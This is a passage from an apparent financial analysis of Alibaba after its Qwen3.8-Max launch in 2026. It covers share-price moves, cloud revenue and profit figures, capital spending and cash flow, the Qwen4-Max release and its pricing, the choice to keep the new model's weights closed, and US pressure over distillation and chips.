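The HK$100 level comes from an 11 November headline that accompanied *【港股收市】恒指跌307點 阿里急瀉6% 領展績後彈高3%*, a closing report from the Hong Kong financial channel Now財經台. It is about 20% below the 3 August close of HK$125.2. The Hang Seng Index fell roughly 6.5%, from above 26,000 at the close on launch day to about 24,315 on 11 November, so Alibaba did much worse than the wider market. The launch gain had disappeared within 100 days, but these prices don't show exactly when, and it may have lasted through the first week or month.

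Technology shares were generally weak in the autumn. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell below 4,000 on 21 October and below 3,800 the next day, according to headlines listed with 第一财经's *恒生科技指数跌超2%* (2026). In its commentary, the outlet blamed rising interest rates abroad and the higher cost of financing AI. The index recovered to about 4,027 by 11 November, then fell again.

The table compares Alibaba with the Hang Seng Tech Index on three days in November.

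| Trading day | Main news | Alibaba | Hang Seng Tech | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Nvidia's chip supplies to China | −6.76% | −2.36% | −4.4 |
| 19 November | Tencent's results and AI spending | Down more than 5% | Down more than 2% | About −3 |
| 20 November | Alibaba's results | Up more than 3% | −3.78% | About +7 |

The figures for 12 November come from 金融界. Now財經台 linked the fall to worries that events at Nvidia, probably the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, would affect chip supplies to China. Investors were also waiting to see how the market would value T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, in its planned listing. Z.ai fell more than 9% and MiniMax more than 7% that day, amid reports that investors had ordered several times as many Anthropic shares as the company was offering. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported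 in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

A week later, Tencent's shares fell more than 6% after its quarterly results. Now財經台 reported that at least ten banks had cut their target prices, worried that a jump in AI spending would reduce Tencent's profit. Alibaba was due to report that evening and had a similar spending problem. Its shares fell too, and the Hang Seng Tech Index closed at 3,649, its lowest in more than two years.

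Alibaba's shares had by then fallen for nine trading days in a row, according to a headline listed with Now財經台's *【阿里】上季經調整盈利飆92% 負自由現金流擴大 盤前升4%後轉跌*. Based on the reported falls, the price dropped from about HK$100 on 11 November to HK$90 or less by 19 November, at least 28% below the launch-day close. METROHK's *阿里半年收入增9%，盈利實質跌7%* (2026) reported that the shares had lost nearly half their value since the start of the year, and calculated that they had gone from 19.6 times annual profit to 9.2 times.

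### Cloud revenue in the June and September quarters

Alibaba has published quarterly results twice since the launch, on 20 August and 19 November. The June-quarter figures come from Alibaba's own announcement. The September-quarter figures come from reports on its announcement in 信報 (*9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*), 证券时报 and 第一财经, and by 曾 (2026) in *港股全线回调恒指周跌超5% 阿里财报亮眼逆势涨逾3% 南向资金单日抄底118亿港元*. Percentages show the change from the same quarter of 2025.

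| RMB billion | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group revenue | 269.0 (+9%) | 271.5 (+10%) |
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 (+45%) | 61.0 (+53%) |
| Growth in cloud revenue from outside customers | +45% | +64% |
| AI product revenue | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Cloud adjusted operating profit | 5.6 (+133%) | 8.8 (+121%) |
| Net profit | 10.4 (−75%) | 64.4 (+213%) |
| Adjusted net profit | 20.7 (−38%) | 19.9 (+92%) |
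| Capital spending | 67.7 (+75%) | 50.5 (+60%) |
| Cash from operations | 22.9 (+11%) | 15.7 (+55%) |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Recurring revenue from outside customers, excluding computing equipment, rose 67% in the September quarter, slightly more than total revenue from those customers, so the cloud growth does not depend on one-off equipment sales. Eddie Wu said this recurring revenue had lifted the cloud unit's overall growth and improved its profitability (程, 2026, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*). In May, Wu had predicted that cloud gross margins would begin improving within one or two quarters. The unit's adjusted operating margin, a related measure, rose from about 9% in the last fiscal year to 12% in the June quarter and 14.5% in the September quarter.

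Qwen3.8-Max's contribution is much harder to determine. The model was on sale for about eight weeks of the September quarter, and Alibaba's published figures combine its sales with those of everything else the cloud unit sells. Moonshot's use of Alibaba's Nvidia chips would also raise cloud revenue, even though Moonshot's models compete with Qwen.

Revenue from AI products grew by 45% between the two quarters, while the rest of the cloud unit's revenue grew by 19%. Wu had told investors in May that AI products would make up more than half of cloud sales to outside customers in about a year, up from 30%. If outside customers account for about three quarters of cloud revenue, AI products' share of those sales had reached nearly 40% by September, roughly on schedule.

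### The ARR targets

Wu also targeted annual recurring revenue (ARR) from models and applications of more than RMB 10 billion in the June quarter and more than RMB 30 billion by the end of the year. The business highlights in the June announcement contain no ARR figure, but the announcement does include AI product revenue, a much broader measure.

An ARR of RMB 10 billion is RMB 2.5 billion a quarter, only a fifth of AI product revenue in the June quarter, so the first target was easily achievable.

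The year-end target is more demanding, since it requires growth of about 20% a month. AI product revenue as a whole grew by about 13% a month between the June and September quarters, so sales of models and applications would have to grow considerably faster than the rest. That is possible, because an office agent such as QwenWork can add subscribers on existing machines, while renting out computing power requires new hardware for each sale. The revenue of the segment that contains the model labs, the Qwen app and QwenWork rose by a third in a quarter, from RMB 3.3 billion to RMB 4.4 billion, or about 10% a month. But this segment excludes model sales through the cloud platform, so its growth doesn't show whether the target is achievable either.

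### Profit, spending and cash

Gains on investments produced much of the 213% rise in net profit, so the rise is a poor measure of how Alibaba's AI business performed. Adjusted net profit, which excludes those gains, was RMB 19.9 billion, 25% below the RMB 26.6 billion that analysts had forecast.

The group's adjusted operating profit rose by about RMB 23.6 billion from a year earlier, with most of the increase coming from e-commerce and roughly RMB 4.8 billion from the cloud unit. E-commerce profit more than tripled, mainly because Alibaba lost much less money on fast delivery. Losses in the segment that develops Qwen widened again, according to SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026). Alibaba had attributed the segment's larger loss in the June quarter to investment in AI and the cost of running the Qwen consumer app.

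Capital spending came to RMB 118 billion over the two quarters. The RMB 380 billion plan of 2025 implied about RMB 127 billion a year, so Alibaba was spending at nearly twice the planned pace. It attributed the June quarter's increase to the timing of purchases, a larger number of ordinary processors for AI agents, and higher prices for chip components. Any part of the increase that came from higher prices did not buy more computing.

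Free cash flow was negative RMB 79 billion over the six months, compared with negative RMB 46.6 billion in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Fast delivery had also used a lot of cash in that earlier year, but by September its losses were shrinking and the total outflow was still larger than a year before. Alibaba attributed the increase to spending on cloud infrastructure, which is now clearly the main cause of the outflow. The outflow would have been larger if cloud customers had not paid more in advance. Those prepayments fit Wu's claim that customers were competing for scarce capacity, but they also bring forward cash that Alibaba would otherwise have received later.

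Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, was more cautious in November than Wu had been in May, when Wu put growth ahead of margin. Xu said Alibaba would invest in AI carefully and according to market conditions, pay attention to its return on capital, and try to restore positive free cash flow as early as possible. Xu did not give a date, so it is hard to know how much spending Alibaba would give up to achieve that.

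### How investors read the November results

The results came out after the Hong Kong market had closed. In New York, the ADSs rose more than 4% in premarket trading, then turned negative. The mixed reaction is understandable, since cloud revenue was 2% above forecast but adjusted profit was well below forecast. The group's total revenue also beat forecasts, according to Proactive's *Alibaba beats revenue estimates but misses earnings forecasts as AI investment weighs* (2026). 曾 described all the core results as better than expected, which was true of revenue but not of adjusted profit.

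Hong Kong investors were more positive the next day. Alibaba rose more than 3% while the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 3.78%, a difference of about seven percentage points, compared with six on the day of the Qwen3.8-Max launch. Some of the launch-day difference was a delayed response to Friday's gain in New York. Alibaba's shares therefore reacted at least as strongly to the cloud results as to the model, relative to other technology shares. Mainland Chinese investors also helped by buying a net HK$11.8 billion of Hong Kong shares, their most since 3 November.

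The rise did not make up for the fall of more than 5% the day before. Cloud profit had meanwhile grown by more than the US$0.6 billion to US$0.8 billion a year needed to justify the August share gain. At the September quarter's rate, the cloud unit would earn about RMB 35 billion a year, some US$3 billion more than in the last fiscal year. The shares fell anyway, so investors must have been worried about something else. Likely concerns are the negative cash flow, the losses on Qwen and the general retreat from technology shares.

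Analysts disagreed about whether the decline had gone far enough. Nie Zhenbang (聶振邦), chief financial analyst at the Hong Kong broker 高歌證券, thought some investors might start buying because the Hang Seng Index had rebounded from a similar level before. But Nie expected American limits on advanced chips to make business harder for Chinese technology companies.

### The September revision and Qwen4-Max

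Alibaba replaced Qwen3.8-Max twice in 15 weeks. The first replacement was the closed September revision, which Artificial Analysis lists as "0902", presumably for 2 September. Alibaba probably kept its per-token prices the same, since the revision's 88% discount for cached input matches the August prices.

Qwen4-Max was a larger change. Alibaba opened a limited preview on 11 November and made the model generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The table compares it with the August model, with prices in US dollars per million tokens. The last row shows the cost of the 64-step agent job used in earlier comparisons.

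| | Qwen3.8-Max, August | Qwen4-Max, November |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 95 billion | 71 billion |
| Input | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Cached input | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Output | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| Example job | $1.58 | $0.68 |
| Weights | Released 12 August | Not released |

The output price is less certain than the rest because it comes from TrustList's *Qwen4-Max* (2026), a software directory page whose launch dates differ slightly from TechNode's. Customers can also pay $1.875 per million tokens to store input for five minutes. If that charge applied to all the new input, the example job would cost $0.73.

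Alibaba's own tests confirm that Qwen3.8-Max was expensive to run. On Work360, the company's internal benchmark of office work, the average task cost $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max and $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Qwen4-Max used 24% to 35% fewer tokens per task, which implies that the average price per token fell by 42% to 50%. The price cuts therefore reduced the cost per task more than the model's efficiency did.

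Alibaba may not have given up much profit to make those cuts. Qwen4-Max uses 25% fewer parameters per token, and input and output prices fell by the same percentage. Alibaba also redesigned the part of the model that refers back to earlier text. That could have made cached input cheaper to serve, although the company may have accepted a lower margin there instead.

With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba regained the price advantage over OpenAI that it had lost by September. At equal token use, the example job costs about a third less on Qwen4-Max than the $1.04 it cost on GPT-6.1 Sol. That is at least six times what it costs on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so Alibaba was competing on price with the leading American models, not the cheapest Chinese ones.

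Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks for which Alibaba published results, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12. In August, Alibaba had presented Qwen3.8-Max as matching or beating Claude Fable 5 on some tests, so Alibaba's position against the best models had not obviously improved.

Alibaba's shares were on a nine-day losing run that included both the start of the new model's preview and its general release. They fell on the day of the release even though the Hang Seng Index did not, as the index's own three-day fall did not begin until 17 November. As with earlier launches, other news could have hidden a positive effect, but the November falls make it hard to argue that a new Qwen flagship reliably lifts the shares.

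### Why Alibaba closed its flagship again

Alibaba has released the weights of only one Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba plans to open the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. This returns it to its practice before August, when it opened smaller models and kept the Max models closed.

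Because Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, other hosts cannot undercut it on its best model, and every paid token goes through Alibaba Cloud or a reseller. Alibaba had an obvious reason to want this, with an ARR target of RMB 30 billion due in December. It also had less need of a free model to attract customers, since they were already waiting for capacity.

Cloud revenue grew faster in the quarter when Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max's weights, and developers who adapted the model may become paying customers later, so these events don't show that releasing them was a mistake. Alibaba's later move away from open weights suggests that it saw the August release as a response to particular conditions, such as strong open models from Moonshot and Z.ai, rather than as a permanent policy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is still available with open weights at that level, so Moonshot could attract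 some of the developers that Alibaba no longer serves.

### American pressure on Alibaba's models

On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

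Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American developers could slow Qwen down by blocking the accounts that collect their models' answers. This would do less harm if distillation is only one factor, and Alibaba could continue to improve Qwen through its own research.

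In a joint report on 20 November, two House committee chairmen went further than the advisory, though their recommendations are not law. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

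Such a ban would cost Alibaba little revenue at first, because an American contractor that runs a downloaded Qwen model on its own servers generally pays Alibaba nothing, unless it sells access on a scale that requires a separate licence. The ban could still discourage developers from building on Qwen, which would weaken the first step in Wu's plan to turn free users into cloud customers. Closing the flagship, Qwen4-Max, makes this problem worse in the United States, because companies that will not send data to a Chinese provider cannot run it themselves, as they could with Qwen3.8-Max.

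Restrictions on chips could do more damage than restrictions on models, because they would also affect Alibaba's sales in China. Alibaba had 38.1% of the Chinese AI cloud market in 2025, the largest share of any company, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that Alibaba cited in August. It needs a steady supply of processors to keep growing there. T-Head's chips provide some protection, and more than 650 outside customers were using them through Alibaba Cloud by June. T-Head has announced a successor to the M890, the Zhenwu V900, but mass production will not begin until the first quarter of 2027.
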